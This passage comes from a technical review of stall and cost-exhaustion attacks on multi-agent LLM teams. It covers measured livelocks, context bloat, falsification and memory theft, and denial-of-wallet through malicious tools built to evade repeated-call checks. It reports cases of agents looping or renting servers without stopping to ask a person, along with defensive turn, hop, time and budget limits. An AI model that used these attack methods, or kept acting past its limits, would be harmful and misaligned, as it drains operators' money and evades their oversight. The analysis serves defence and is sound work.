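Some stalls leave damage that a restart doesn't repair. *When Agents Do Not Stop* considers agents whose actions have side effects, such as writing files, updating databases or opening support tickets. If an agent that opens tickets loops forty times, it may leave forty tickets behind. *MalTool* (2026), a study of malicious tools, includes one that encrypts the files holding an agent's memory, knowledge base or credentials. A restarted agent still couldn't read them.

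Hijacking a team can also give the attacker something to use or sell, whereas stalling it only harms the victim. That harm might appeal to a competitor or an extortionist. *Your Token Is Gone* (2026) proposes a defensive use, which is to use up the tokens of scammers who run their schemes with language models.

### Stalls, thefts and false answers on one system

*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) reports thirteen attacks on the same team of agents. The team used AgentNet (Yang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), a system with no orchestrator. An agent that receives a task does whatever part it can and passes the rest to another agent, chosen by the abilities that each agent advertises. Each handover is a hop. An agent that judges the task complete sends the answer to the user.

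The team had four workers, and its tasks came from HiddenBench, the benchmark in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025). Each task divides the necessary facts among the agents so that none can solve it alone. After training the team on 20 tasks, Laws and colleagues tested each attack in 100 runs, five on each of 20 new tasks. In each run, one randomly chosen worker was malicious.

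No web page was involved, so the results show what a hostile team member can do, but not how often planted text could make an agent hostile. Theft is also easier in this set-up than in the invoicing example, because the malicious worker belongs to the attacker, who therefore obtains any secret that reaches it.

Four of the attacks targeted availability. In weakest-link delegation, the malicious worker always passes the task to its least capable colleague, which will probably have to pass it on again. In a livelock, it repeatedly gives the task to an honest agent with instructions to return the result. In context bloat, it pads the task with text that every later agent has to read. As a self-appointed coordinator, it rewrites the task so that all work must go through the malicious worker and only that worker can answer the user.

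These are the results for gpt-6.1-sol, the stronger of the two models tested, together with three of the attacks that had other aims:

| Attack | Outcome | Hops | Input tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% correct | 2.91 | 24,440 | 45 seconds |
| Weakest-link delegation | 74% correct | 6.7× | 3.7× | 2.7× |
| Livelock | 82% correct | 12.3× | 3.5× | 2.4× |
| Context bloat | 84% correct | 1.4× | 7.7× | 1.3× |
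| Self-appointed coordinator | 79% correct | 12.3× | 5.8× | 2.7× |
| Direct falsification | 100% success | 0.7× | 0.3× | 0.4× |
| Memory theft from one agent | 94% leaked | 1.5× | 0.8× | 1.1× |
| Memory theft from every other agent | 93% leaked | 2.2× | 1.1× | 1.3× |

The multiples cover only runs in which the task reached the malicious worker, which were 63% to 72% of runs for these attacks. The baseline is the same team without an attacker. For direct falsification, in which the worker gives the user a wrong answer, the researchers counted only runs that the team got right without an attacker, which barely changes the baseline.

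The leak percentages measure how closely the stolen text matched records of earlier tasks. They cover only the records that the victim had retrieved as relevant to the current task, so 94% doesn't mean that the attacker obtained 94% of an agent's memory.

The 82% accuracy for livelock seems to cover all 100 runs, because no whole number of correct answers among the 64 runs that reached the attacker would round to 82%. Even if the other 36 runs were all correct, at least 46 of the 64 that reached the attacker, or 72%, still produced the right answer. By the same reasoning, at least 59% of the answers under weakest-link delegation were right. Most of these runs were slow and expensive but did not fail. However, deployed agents often have timeouts, step limits and cost budgets, according to *OTora*, and a strict enough limit would have stopped many of these runs before they produced a correct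 answer.

Researchers disagree about whether to classify stalls and wrong answers together. An and colleagues call both "disruption", while Wang and colleagues separate attacks that mislead from attacks that drain resources. The AgentNet results support separating them. Direct falsification ruined every answer it could and made the runs faster, whereas context bloat multiplied the input but left most answers correct.

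The other model, Qwen3.8-27B, was correct in only 38% of runs without an attack. A livelock took 9.8 times the usual hops and 2.3 times the input tokens, and accuracy fell to 28%. Weakest-link delegation raised accuracy to 43%. Laws and colleagues suggest that the extra hops gave agents more chances to share their facts, though the five-point difference could easily be chance. Context bloat increased the input by only half, because the researchers had to shorten the padding to fit the model's context window. Memory theft leaked only 55%, mainly because Qwen declined the request more often.

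### What ended the livelocks?

Laws and colleagues define a livelock as repeating indefinitely, but the runs with gpt-6.1-sol averaged about 36 hops ($12.3 \times 2.91$) and lasted less than two minutes. They don't report what stopped these runs or whether there was a limit on hops.

In the AgentNet algorithm that Yang and colleagues published, processing stops when a task returns to an agent that has already handled it, so a livelock among four workers would end after four hops at most. The software that Laws and colleagues tested looped for longer, so it must have lacked this check or applied it differently. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) limited AgentNet to three forward hops and five executions per task, which would also have stopped the loop much earlier.

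A time limit may have ended the loop. In one test of a monitor, Laws and colleagues describe the attack as asking for the task back "until time runs out". An honest agent could also have ended the loop by answering the user instead of returning its result to the malicious worker, which would explain why so many answers were correct. Or the malicious worker may have stopped after a set number of rounds. With gpt-6.1-sol, the livelock and the self-appointed coordinator averaged the same number of hops, which a common limit on many of the runs could explain. But with Qwen, they averaged about 19 and 16.

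The meaning of the 12.3 figure depends on why the loop ended. If honest agents broke out of it, the figure measures how long the attack could hold them. If a limit stopped the runs, the figure mostly measures that limit, and a higher limit would have produced a larger number.

In one of the loops in *Your Token Is Gone*, three agents of equal rank have to agree unanimously, but each has a different standard. One accepts only an analytic derivation, another demands evidence that a computer can run, and the third looks for unresolved assumptions and rejects early agreement. No answer can satisfy all three, so the loop continues until it reaches an external limit on rounds, tokens, time or safety. The paper calls this a deadlock, but it is a livelock in the usual sense, because the agents keep replying.

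If $P_{r,j}$ and $C_{r,j}$ are the input and output tokens of agent $j$ in round $r$, the round uses

$$T_r = \sum_{j} (P_{r,j} + C_{r,j})$$

tokens, summed over the three agents. Only the latest objection carries over to the next round, so the prompts don't have to keep growing. If the rounds stay about the same size, the total grows in proportion to their number rather than quadratically, and the loop can run for a long time without filling a context window.

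### What costs reveal

In the AgentNet tests, three of the four stalls took more than twice the normal time and more than six times the normal number of hops. Memory theft from one agent took 1.1 times the normal time and used fewer input tokens than usual. An operator who watches cost and hop counts would therefore notice many stalls but few thefts. Direct falsification would stand out only as an unusually quick run.

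No single measure is enough even for detecting stalls. Context bloat hardly changes the number of hops or the time taken, but it clearly increases the number of input tokens. A livelock was much easier to spot in the hop count than it would have been on the bill, because each of its hops used about 2,400 input tokens, compared with 8,400 in a normal run.

An attack that steals memories from every other agent may also be easier to notice. It required 2.2 times the usual hops, which might trigger an alarm even though accuracy was 90% and the user would have had no reason to complain. These figures are all averages, and Laws and colleagues don't report how much normal runs vary, so we can't tell from their results how often an alarm set at, say, twice the usual number of hops would go off without an attack. Catching less noticeable thefts requires a person or another model to read the messages.

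### Combining a stall with a theft

Laws and colleagues ran their attacks one at a time, so they didn't measure combinations. The clearest measured case is the Telephone Loop, which depends on one small piece of leaked information, the shopping agent's role.

*Prompt Infection* (2024) describes self-copying text that can lead to data theft, malicious actions or disruption, but this range of outcomes doesn't show that an attacker can steal from a team and stall it in the same run.

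None of these studies measured whether a stall can hide a theft, though it seems plausible. In the invoicing team, the reviewer could email the invoices to the attacker before the coder and tester start passing the task back and forth. The operator might then find thousands of log entries about rounding, assume a bug and restart the team without noticing the one extra email. But the loop could just as easily expose the theft, because without it the run would have looked normal and the operator might not have opened the log.

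Stalling a team after a theft might instead give the attacker more time, for instance by keeping an agent too busy to report a suspicious login. This is also untested.

The order of the two attacks matters because a stall can prevent the theft. If the planted text persuades the researcher that its work is never complete, the researcher won't report to the planner, and the instruction to steal the invoices won't reach the tester. A stall can also hinder its own spread, since an agent that spends its turns on pointless searches isn't using them to send copies of the planted text.

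Suppose a looping agent sends a message containing the planted text with probability $s$ on each turn, and the software stops it after $N$ turns. The chance that the text gets out is

$$1 - (1 - s)^N.$$

With $s = 0.02$, this is 33% for a limit of 20 turns and 87% for a limit of 100. A turn limit could therefore reduce the spread of an attack as well as its cost.

CORBA avoids this conflict between looping and spreading because its agents stay busy by sending copies. For other stalls, the closest evidence comes from *AgentWorm*, where the denial-of-service payload spread about as well as the other two payloads. But that payload used up the host computer's resources rather than the agent's turns, and the trade-off between looping and spreading remains unmeasured.

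## What does a stalled team cost its operator?

The token bill for a loop grows faster than the number of calls, because the agent rereads its history on every call. If the first prompt has $P$ tokens and each call adds $T$ more, including the model's output and the tool's reply, $N$ calls read $NP + TN(N-1)/2$ input tokens. In the earlier example of a hundred calls, with $P = 2{,}000$ and $T = 1{,}000$, the total was 5.15 million. By the hundredth call, the loop has added 99,000 tokens to the prompt, and the model has read each of them 50 times on average.

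### When agents share a history

The total rises further when several agents read the same message history, as they did in the CORBA broadcast tests. Suppose $m$ agents each post $T$ tokens per round and reread everything from earlier rounds. In round $r$ the shared history contains $(r-1)mT$ tokens, and each of the $m$ agents reads it along with its own starting prompt. Over $R$ rounds, the team reads

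$$mRP + m^2 T\,\frac{R(R-1)}{2}$$

tokens. With $P = 2{,}000$, $T = 200$ and $R = 20$, one agent reads 78,000 tokens and five agents read 1.15 million, almost 15 times as many. Five agents with separate histories would read 390,000 between them. Sharing the history triples that figure because every message has five readers instead of one.

For a given number of calls, a team with a shared history reads about as many tokens as one agent, although the square on $m$ makes teams look worse. Five agents make 100 calls in 20 rounds, and a single agent making 100 calls with the same $T$ would read 1.19 million tokens, slightly more than the team. The danger is that five agents working in parallel reach the hundredth call about five times sooner, so the operator has less time to notice the stall.

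In the invoicing team, a message normally goes to one recipient, so if the coder, tester and reviewer pass a task around with the whole discussion attached, only one agent reads the discussion at each handover. The single-agent formula then applies, with $N$ as the number of handovers.

### What caching and summaries save

Caching reduces the bill less than it reduces the computation. Bolin wrote that computation grows linearly with cache hits, but providers may still charge a lower rate for every cached token. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the listed prices for Mistral Small 4 as 15 cents per million tokens of new input, 1.5 cents for cached input and 60 cents for output.

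At those prices, the input for the hundred-call loop costs 77 cents without caching. With a perfect cache, it would cost 9 cents, because the model would read about 5.05 million cached tokens and only 101,000 new ones. Input for the hundred-call loop would still cost 37 times as much as for the ten-call loop, compared with 79 times without a cache. If the model wrote all 1,000 tokens that each call adds, output would add another 6 cents, a large part of the bill when caching works well.

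Real caches can fall well short of this. In 20 sessions of four turns each on Mistral, 58% of the input tokens came from the cache, which halved the cost. In 20 similar sessions on Groq, another provider, only 2% did, and the cost fell by 0.9%.

Once the software starts replacing the history with a summary at regular intervals, the bill grows in proportion to the number of calls. If it writes a 1,000-token summary after every ten calls, the hundred-call loop reads about 740,000 tokens and uses another 116,000 to produce the nine summaries. The total is about a sixth of the original 5.15 million.

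However, summaries also keep the context window from filling, so the loop can continue until something else stops it. Without them, the same loop would fill a window of 200,000 tokens after about 200 calls, having read about 20 million tokens in total.

Zhang and colleagues tested shorter histories on 12 ordinary tasks with two providers. They kept all earlier tool replies, deleted them, or used ordinary code to reduce them to short lists of facts. Keeping everything cost 21% to 36% more than the alternatives. Deleting the replies saved money, but the agents then completed only 2 of 12 tasks that depended on them, compared with 10 or 11 when they had the lists of facts. The savings were typically about a hundredth of a cent per session, so these runs are weak evidence about a loop of a hundred calls.

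### How large are the measured increases?

*Persistent Billable State* studies denial of wallet, a cloud-computing term for an attack that exhausts the victim's money through metered services. The attacker controls a remote tool that the victim's agent already has permission to use. The tool's replies have the correct format and look relevant, but they contain padding and a reason to call again. The attacker doesn't need the victim's password or access to the victim's computer.

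Zhang and colleagues carried out 243 runs, including harmless ones for comparison, with six families of models. For each run, they divided the total input tokens by the input tokens of the first call. The highest ratio was 14,293, with Mistral Large.

This factor depends heavily on how many tokens the run starts with. The researchers began each attack with a request of 2 to 10 tokens. The hundred-call loop above would have a factor of 2,575 without any attacker. If its first prompt had 200 tokens instead of 2,000, the factor would be 24,850, even though the loop would read slightly fewer tokens overall. In the harmless runs, the median factor ranged from 1 to 55 depending on the model, and one GPT-4o run reached 209.

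Other researchers chose different baselines:

| Study | What the factor compares | Highest factor |
|---|---|---|
| *Persistent Billable State*, by Zhang and colleagues | Input tokens in the whole run, divided by input tokens in the same run's first call | 14,293 |
| *Beyond Max Tokens*, by Zhou and colleagues | Average output tokens per query, divided by the average for the same queries with an honest tool server | 658 |
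| *Overthinking Loops in Agents* | Tokens used when malicious tools lead the agent in a cycle, relative to a baseline that Zhang and colleagues don't specify when they cite the figure | 142 |

The first attack's factor is 22 times the second's, but that ratio doesn't measure their relative power, because one factor counts what the model read and the other counts what it wrote. An ordinary multi-step task can score 50 on the first measure but by definition scores 1 on the second. All three figures are also maximums, so they don't describe a typical attack.

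Amplification factors can mislead even within one study. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, ByteDance's Seed-32B had a factor of only 95, compared with 658 for Mistral Large on the same queries, but it wrote 58% more tokens under attack. Its factor was lower because it wrote more to begin with, averaging 950 tokens with an honest server.

The experimenters' limits also affect the results. Zhou and colleagues gave a comparison attack six tool calls to match their own attack. With their cap on response length, six calls could produce at most 98,304 tokens, and Seed-32B's average of 90,298 was close to that ceiling. With more calls, the factors would probably have been higher. The saved records for the main runs in *Persistent Billable State* don't include the maximum number of turns, so readers can't tell from them how much a turn limit lowered the factors.

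### From factors to dollars

Zhang and colleagues could apply list prices to 78 runs, of which 69 were attacks. The median attack cost 72 cents and the most expensive cost $3.40. The median harmless run cost 1.4 cents and the most expensive cost 2.5 cents. The median attack therefore cost about 50 times as much as the median harmless run, which is a serious increase but far below the thousands that the token factor suggests. This multiple is rough because only nine harmless runs had prices.

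A few dollars matter little to most companies, but a popular tool that is compromised may affect many runs. If a company's agents used one in 1,000 runs a day, the median attack would cost $715 a day instead of $14.

Most of the added cost seems to come from making the agent run for more turns. Attacked sessions with four turns and four tool calls cost between 0.88 and 1.31 times as much as harmless sessions with the same counts. Llama 3.3 70B stopped within two turns in all nine runs of the most direct attack, and its median amplification factor was 40, slightly below its median of 42 for harmless work. The median rose to 113 when the tool began with small, ordinary-looking replies and added the padding later. Across 24 combinations of model and attack, the average number of turns correlated with the amplification factor at 0.79.

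An attacker who wants to run up the operator's bill therefore gains more by sending plausible text than by sending a lot of text at once. That fits the LoopTrap experiments, in which text adapted to the task kept agents working longer than fixed templates did.

### What the attacker pays

None of these factors includes the attacker's spending. In network attacks, an amplification factor usually compares the traffic the attacker sends with the traffic that reaches the victim. The nearest equivalent here would compare the tokens an attacker supplies with the tokens the victim's agents process.

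In the five-agent team with a shared history, a 1,000-token message present from the first round adds 100,000 input tokens to the operator's usage over 20 rounds, because five agents each read it 20 times, whether or not they obey it. If the attacker put the text on a web page, reaching another team costs the attacker almost nothing extra.

Preparation can cost the attacker more. Zhou and colleagues wrote the text for their malicious tool server using a search program that edited the wording, tried it on the target model and kept the edits that worked. An attacker can reuse successful wording as the starting point for other tools. A version written by hand still produced tens of thousands of tokens per query, though the agents completed the task less often.

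Nakamura and colleagues compared the attacker's costs with the agents' in their *Terrarium* testbed. Ten agents running on GPT-4.1-mini had to schedule meetings while the attacker tried to overfill their context windows. The researchers counted an attack as successful if it made the model's interface return an error, which happened in all 30 runs. They report that the attack cost only a fraction of what the agents spent on the task, and that it became cheaper as more agents took part, but they don't give the amounts.

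The effect of team size makes sense because agents with a shared history fill much of the context window themselves. Suppose the window holds 128,000 tokens, each agent starts with a 2,000-token prompt and posts 200 tokens per round, and the attack begins after 20 rounds. A team of five will have posted 20,000 tokens by then, so the attacker must supply 106,000 to fill the window, compared with 46,000 for a team of twenty, which will have posted 80,000.

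This attack may not increase the operator's token bill, because an error can end the run early. The operator still pays for the discussion up to that point and gets no schedule.

### Overruns without an attacker

Outside the laboratory, the best-documented losses are accidents. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 confirmed reports of agents exceeding their budgets between 2023 and 2026, across 18 families of software. Two people classified the reports independently, with high agreement (Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

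Khan groups the overruns into eight clusters by the software design that allowed them rather than by who caused them. The catalogue is good evidence that the problem isn't confined to one badly written framework. It can't show how common overruns are, because Khan doesn't count the runs that stayed within budget.

The largest accidental bill in these accounts went to an unnamed financial-services company. Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, reported the case in *AI risk and resilience* (2026), and Pogorelec (2026) covered the report for Help Net Security in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*. Churchill's (2026) blog post, *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, cites both and gives the fullest retelling.

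According to Churchill, the company had an agent that corrected anomalies in its accounts and could read and write to the billing databases. The agent found a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to fix the record instead of stopping or asking a person. In less than an hour, it made more than 15,000 paid calls, ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live transactions.

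Those numbers imply an unusual loop. It made more than four calls a second, which suggests that many ran in parallel. Each call cost about $3.30, nearly as much as the most expensive complete session in *Persistent Billable State*. At Mistral Small 4's input price, $3.30 would buy 22 million tokens, far more than a model normally reads in one call. The agent must have used a much more expensive model, or other paid services must account for much of the bill. Churchill describes the calls as "high-cost" but doesn't identify them. The case shows how quickly an agent can spend money when nothing stops it, but an operator can't use it to estimate the cost of a loop of ordinary model calls.

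*AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) describes a smaller accident that involved no loop. A hobbyist asked an agent to scan an amateur computer network, and the agent rented five large servers from Amazon for a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have handled. The bill reached $6,531 within 24 hours. Amazon reduced it to $1,894, and the hobbyist asked the community for donations. Counting tokens would have given poor warning of this bill, because a server keeps costing money after the agent that rented it stops.

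### Bills caused by attackers

Criminals have caused large AI bills by stealing access rather than by trapping agents in loops. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes victims with hundreds of thousands of dollars in fraudulent cloud charges and an underground market for the stolen credentials. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that charges sometimes exceeded $100,000 in a single day. The affected companies were in financial services, retail, technology and transport.

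In these cases the attackers use stolen credentials to run models on the victim's account. The victim's own agents can keep working normally unless the account reaches a limit, and changing the credentials should end the attack. A team that has read a planted instruction stops working normally, and new credentials don't fix that, so these bills are weak evidence of how often agents get stalled.

Attackers also use prompt injection outside the laboratory. Mandiant responded to a series of break-ins in March 2026 linked to a group called TeamPCP, which used injected text to manipulate AI programming assistants and security scanners. But the group was stealing credentials and data, so this was hijacking rather than denial of service.

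None of these reports contains a confirmed case of someone using planted text to stall a team or run up its bill. However, *Autonomy Comes with Costs* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which Zhang and colleagues cite, found 36 weaknesses that let an attacker exhaust resources in 16 of 20 open-source agents. One likely reason for the lack of cases is that attackers can sell stolen model access but earn nothing directly from stalling a stranger's agents.

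Another possible reason is that victims don't recognise the attacks. In the accounting case, someone able to submit a malformed record could perhaps have caused the same loop on purpose, without including any instruction that the model could detect. The agent's log might have looked the same. An operator who finds a broken record and a failed tool will probably repair both and close the case. The lack of confirmed attacks is therefore reasonable evidence that they aren't yet a common and obvious problem, but weak evidence that they never happen.

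### Costs that aren't on the token bill

The length of a delay depends more on when someone notices than on how long the agents loop. In the AgentNet tests, a livelock added only about a minute to the average run. But if the invoicing team starts work on Friday evening and nobody checks until Monday, the euro prices are a weekend late, whether the team loops until Sunday or refuses to continue after the first minute.

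A stalled agent can also slow down unrelated work. Zhou and colleagues ran a harmless job on the same eight-processor machine as 25 simultaneous queries. When the queries used the malicious tool server, the harmless job's speed fell by about half on average, and by 65% in one test with Seed-32B. The long runs took up more of the memory that the processors use to store earlier computation for each conversation, with peak use rising from less than 1% in most harmless tests to between 35% and 74%.

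Energy use rose by a factor of roughly 100 to 560, in the most extreme case from 5.6 watt-hours to about 3,160. That is only about three kilowatt-hours, so for a company with its own hardware, the lost capacity probably matters more than the electricity. Background scripts with no stopping condition, like those an agent started for Shapira and colleagues, can also occupy a machine without using any more tokens.

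Repeated actions can do the operator more harm than the expense of the calls that caused them. In the invoicing team, the reviewer is the most dangerous agent because it can email customers. If it emailed them about the new prices on every loop, the company would have to apologise to them as well as fix the software.

Someone also has to investigate the stall. Suppose an engineer whose time costs $80 an hour spends three hours reading the log, finding the poisoned page and checking which files changed. The investigation would cost $240, about 70 times as much as the most expensive session that Zhang and colleagues priced. It may take longer if the stall looks like a bug, as the Telephone Loop did.

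A spending cap limits the bill but can increase the other losses. If the team reaches its cap before it finishes, the operator has paid for an incomplete job. If several teams draw on the same capped account, a loop in the invoicing team can also stop teams that never read the poisoned page.

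## Which turn limits, timeouts and budgets stop a loop?

A limit ends a run after a fixed number of steps, minutes or dollars, even if no one has noticed an attack. The software around the model enforces the limit, so the run stops even if planted text has caused the model to keep going. But each kind of limit measures only one quantity, such as steps or time, and an attack that uses little of that quantity can continue.

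| Limit | What it counts | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per agent | Passes through one agent's loop | Termination poisoning, or an order to repeat an action | Work handed to other agents, and loops inside a single step |
| Recursion depth | Levels of agents that start other agents | A chain in which each agent starts the next | Many agents started on one level |
| Hops per message | Handovers of a task or message | Circular delegation | An agent that loops on its own |
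| Time per call | Seconds spent on one model or tool call | A tool that never replies, or a very long response | Many short calls |
| Deadline per task | Time since the task began | Deadlock and slow conversations | A fast, expensive loop |
| Repeated-call check | Identical tool calls | Fetching the same page again and again | A loop whose calls differ slightly |
| Token or money budget | Usage by a run, an agent or a team | Padding and large bills | Agents that wait without using tokens |

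None of these limits helps against a refusal, which ends the run early. Most of them also fail to stop the Telephone Loop, because it crashes the run after only two delegations.

### Steps per agent

LangGraph, an open-source framework from the company LangChain, represents a run as a graph whose nodes are functions that can call models or tools. Its "recursion limit" counts steps through the graph, not levels of recursion. LangChain's *Graph API* gave the default as 25 steps in August 2025, and two later LangChain reference pages, *RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR* from July 2026 and *recursion_limit* from August, give the same number. The July page describes a component that also treats 25 as a minimum. If an operator sets a lower value, such as 10, the component rejects it and uses the next configured value or the default, so the run may be allowed 25 steps or more.

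Nodes that run in parallel share a step, so five agents working in parallel can take 125 turns within a limit of 25 steps. In the LangChain forum thread *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, nirgi asked why a run with 17 model calls and 60 tool calls had stayed within a limit of 50. Another user, pawel-twardziak, worked out from the source code that each model call takes one step and each round of parallel tool calls also takes one, so the run had used about 33 to 35 steps.

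By the same count, a basic agent that alternates between the model and its tools can call the model 12 times within a limit of 25. Add-on code that runs as a separate node before each model call reduces that to 8. Adding a security check this way can therefore shorten every agent's run, even if the limit stays the same.

Tool calls have no such ceiling, because planted text could lead the model to request dozens of searches at once. The forum answer recommends separate limits on model calls and tool calls, and a much higher step limit as a last resort. Its example allows 15 model calls, 60 tool calls and 200 steps.

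According to *When Agents Do Not Stop*, OpenAI's Agents SDK sets a maximum number of turns and raises an error when a run exceeds it, CrewAI limits an agent's iterations, and AutoGen lets developers set a turn limit or another condition for ending a conversation. Because frameworks count different things, the same number can allow very different amounts of work. Defaults can also change between versions, so an operator is safer setting the limit explicitly and testing how much work it allows.

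When a run reaches LangGraph's limit, the developer has to decide whether the limit was too low. LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* advises developers to look for a cycle, such as two nodes that always lead to each other. If the graph is merely complex, they can raise the limit, as the document's example does to 1,000. If a planted page caused the run to reach the limit, raising it to 1,000 gives the attack 40 times as many steps as the default.

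### Depth and hops

A depth limit caps the length of a chain in which each task starts the next. Bubble, a service for building apps without writing code, applies one to automated workflows, which can loop by scheduling each other much as agents do. According to Bubble's *Infinite recursion protection*, the service terminates any workflow scheduled beyond a maximum depth. Bubble describes this as a backstop for the whole app and recommends limits on individual workflows as the main control. One reason to use both is that a depth limit doesn't restrict how many tasks run at the same level, so a planner could start 1,000 researchers and go only one level deep.

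A hop limit counts handovers, including those that go back to an earlier agent. Email has long needed a similar limit, because two servers that forward a mailbox to each other could pass one message back and forth forever. Each server adds a line to the message's header, so a server can count the lines and reject a message that has too many. Programs can also label their automatic replies as such, which keeps two out-of-office notices from answering each other. Ash and Flux, the two agents that talked for nine days, would have needed a similar rule.

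Hop counts are harder to keep for agents than for mail servers, because a mail server forwards the same message with its header intact, while an agent usually writes a new message. If the researcher copies a planted instruction into a new report, the count restarts at zero unless the team's software takes the count of the message that prompted the report and adds one. In a shared chat, several messages may have prompted the reply. The software could use the highest count in the history, but then an honest conversation would also reach the hop limit.

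Operators will probably have to keep the hop count themselves. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang and colleagues note that its July 2026 version treats each request as independent and leaves the host, the software that runs the agent, to assemble the conversation. They suggest information that protocols could report to the host, such as total usage and the task's budget, but they don't include a hop count.

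In the invoicing team, a hop limit could end circular delegation but could do little to stop a planted instruction from spreading. A limit of 12 hops would stop the coder, tester and reviewer after four trips around their circle. But text planted through the researcher reaches the planner in one hop and everyone else in two, while the team's normal job needs at least four hops to go from the researcher through the planner, coder and tester to the reviewer. Any limit that allows the job therefore also allows the planted text to reach the whole team.

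### Time limits

Temporal makes software that keeps long-running programs going through failures. An example in Temporal's *LangGraph integration* gives each node 30 seconds per attempt and at most three attempts. These settings would keep a tool server that never replies from stalling a run indefinitely, and they limit how long one model response can take. But each step can last 90 seconds, plus any pause between attempts. With a limit of 25 steps, a tool that fails slowly could hold up a run for more than 37 minutes without exceeding any of these limits. Temporal still labels the integration pre-release.

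When a guardrail's safety check reaches its time limit, the software must either let the action through unscreened or block it. An attacker who can slow the check down may benefit either way.

A deadline limits the time for the whole task. The forum answer includes a program that checks the elapsed time before every model call and ends the run after 30 seconds. This stops a long series of short calls, but it can't interrupt a call that has already started. It also can't end a true deadlock, because agents that are silently waiting for each other never make the next model call. Only a timer outside the agents can enforce the deadline in that case.

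Deadlines and token budgets stop different loops. A budget of 100,000 tokens wouldn't have stopped Ash and Flux within nine days, but a one-day deadline would have. A one-hour deadline would have come too late for the agent that spent $50,000 trying to repair an accounting record.

A deadline or budget may not stop what an agent has left running, such as background scripts or rented servers. The operator needs to terminate these along with the agent.

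### Repeated-call checks

CrewAI's October change stops agents from repeating the same tool call, which helps against crude loops. The check doesn't need a model and can act after two or three calls, long before a budget runs out.

It is also easy to evade. One of the attacks in *Persistent Billable State* changes the format and length of the tool's reply each time, and another sends the agent from tool to tool, so that each tool's log contains only part of the loop. Zhang and colleagues designed both to defeat checks that look for fixed patterns. Termination poisoning can evade it without being designed to, because an agent that treats its research as incomplete will search for something new.

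Strict checks for repeated calls can also stop legitimate work. An agent waiting for a test to finish may make the same call ten times and get a different answer on the last one. Comparing results as well as calls would help, since five identical calls with identical replies are a better sign of a loop than the calls alone. But an attacker who controls the tool can evade this check by making each reply slightly different.

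### A limit must cover the path that repeats

A program can have a limit and still loop forever if the limit applies to the wrong part of it. This is the main point of *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou and three colleagues, July 2026), which describes a checker that finds such loops by reading source code. It traces the possible paths from one model call, tool call or handover to another, then tests whether a fixed limit applies to each path.

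Their central example comes from bisheng, an open-source project. One function handles requests to a particular model, and in outline it does this:

```
while the model has not finished, or is asking for a tool:
    send the whole history to the model
    for each tool call in the reply:
        if it is a web search:
            add the request and a tool message to the history
        otherwise:
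            leave this inner loop
return the reply
```

The outer loop ends only when the model stops calling tools. The instruction to leave the inner loop doesn't end the outer one, although it looks like a safety exit. Each pass lengthens the history, so the next call costs more. An attacker who can place text in the search results might keep the loop going by giving the model reasons to search again.

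The code around this function treats it as a single model call. If an agent with a 25-step limit calls the function, the whole loop may run inside one step, and the step count won't rise. The function needs its own limit, such as ten passes or two minutes.

A second example, from an NVIDIA assistant, retries with no limit whenever the model returns an empty or malformed answer. Each time, it adds a message to the history asking for a proper answer. The function looks like a LangGraph node, but even if it runs as one, LangGraph's own limit won't apply to the retries.

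The reverse mistake is to limit only the inner loop. Suppose the tester may take at most ten steps each time it receives the invoicing program, but the reviewer can send the program back any number of times. Every test run ends, but the team can still loop forever. The number of returns also has to be limited.

Hou and colleagues scanned 6,549 public projects that use one of eight agent frameworks. Their program found 340 suspicious loops, and a language model narrowed these to 74. Two researchers then read the code and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects. The most common failures were unlimited retries (17), unlimited repeated tool calls (16), and conversations between agents with no turn limit (14).

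These figures don't give the share of projects with such a fault. The program can miss loops, and two simpler methods found seven more in the same projects. Repeating the automatic steps also gave slightly different results, and one run caught only 60 of the 68 confirmed failures. A failure counted as confirmed if the code had no strong limit on a costly loop, even if no one had made it run forever.

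An operator can reduce the risk of leaving a path without a limit by placing one where all model calls must pass, such as a gateway between the company and its model provider. A step counter could miss the calls in the bisheng loop, but each call would still go through the gateway.

### Why separate limits don't bound a team

Even if every agent has a working limit, the team as a whole may be able to do far more work than the operator expects. Suppose each agent can take 10 steps, and each step can start another agent with 10 steps of its own. Over three levels, that allows

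$$10 + 10^2 + 10^3 = 1{,}110$$

steps. No agent exceeds its limit, and a depth limit of three doesn't prevent it. A fourth level would raise the total to 11,110.

Spending limits multiply in the same way. The three levels contain $1 + 10 + 100 = 111$ agents, so a cap of 10 cents per agent allows a total of $11.10. If retries let the software attempt each step three times and every attempt can start a new agent, each agent has 30 chances to start another, and the total becomes $30 + 30^2 + 30^3 = 27{,}930$ attempts.

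One way to limit a whole team is to have all its agents draw on a single counter. Another is to start with a fixed budget and have each agent that delegates work hand over part of its share. If the planner has $5 and gives the researcher $1, the planner has $4 left. The researcher can divide its dollar among any number of helpers, but together they can't spend more than $1. The team's total stays at $5 however many times its agents delegate and however many helpers they use.

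A looping researcher can use up the money that the coder needs under a shared counter, but dividing the budget limits the waste to the researcher's own dollar. Division requires the planner to guess each agent's needs in advance, though, and an honest researcher that needs $1.20 will stop early while other agents have money to spare.

### Khan's budget software

Khan, who catalogued the overruns in *Token Budgets*, also wrote a program that divides budgets in this way. Before each model call, it estimates the highest likely cost and reserves that amount, or blocks the call if the budget can't cover it. After the call, it returns any unused amount to the budget.

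Khan first compared the program with existing tools on a retry loop with a cap of 2 cents. LangGraph with a limit of 20 steps, CrewAI with 5 iterations and AutoGen with 4 turns all exceeded the cap in every one of 30 runs. None of these settings limits spending directly, but Khan's catalogue shows that developers use them to control costs. Two tools that track spending also exceeded the cap every time, because they check the total after a call has returned and so allow one call too many. Khan's program never exceeded the cap.

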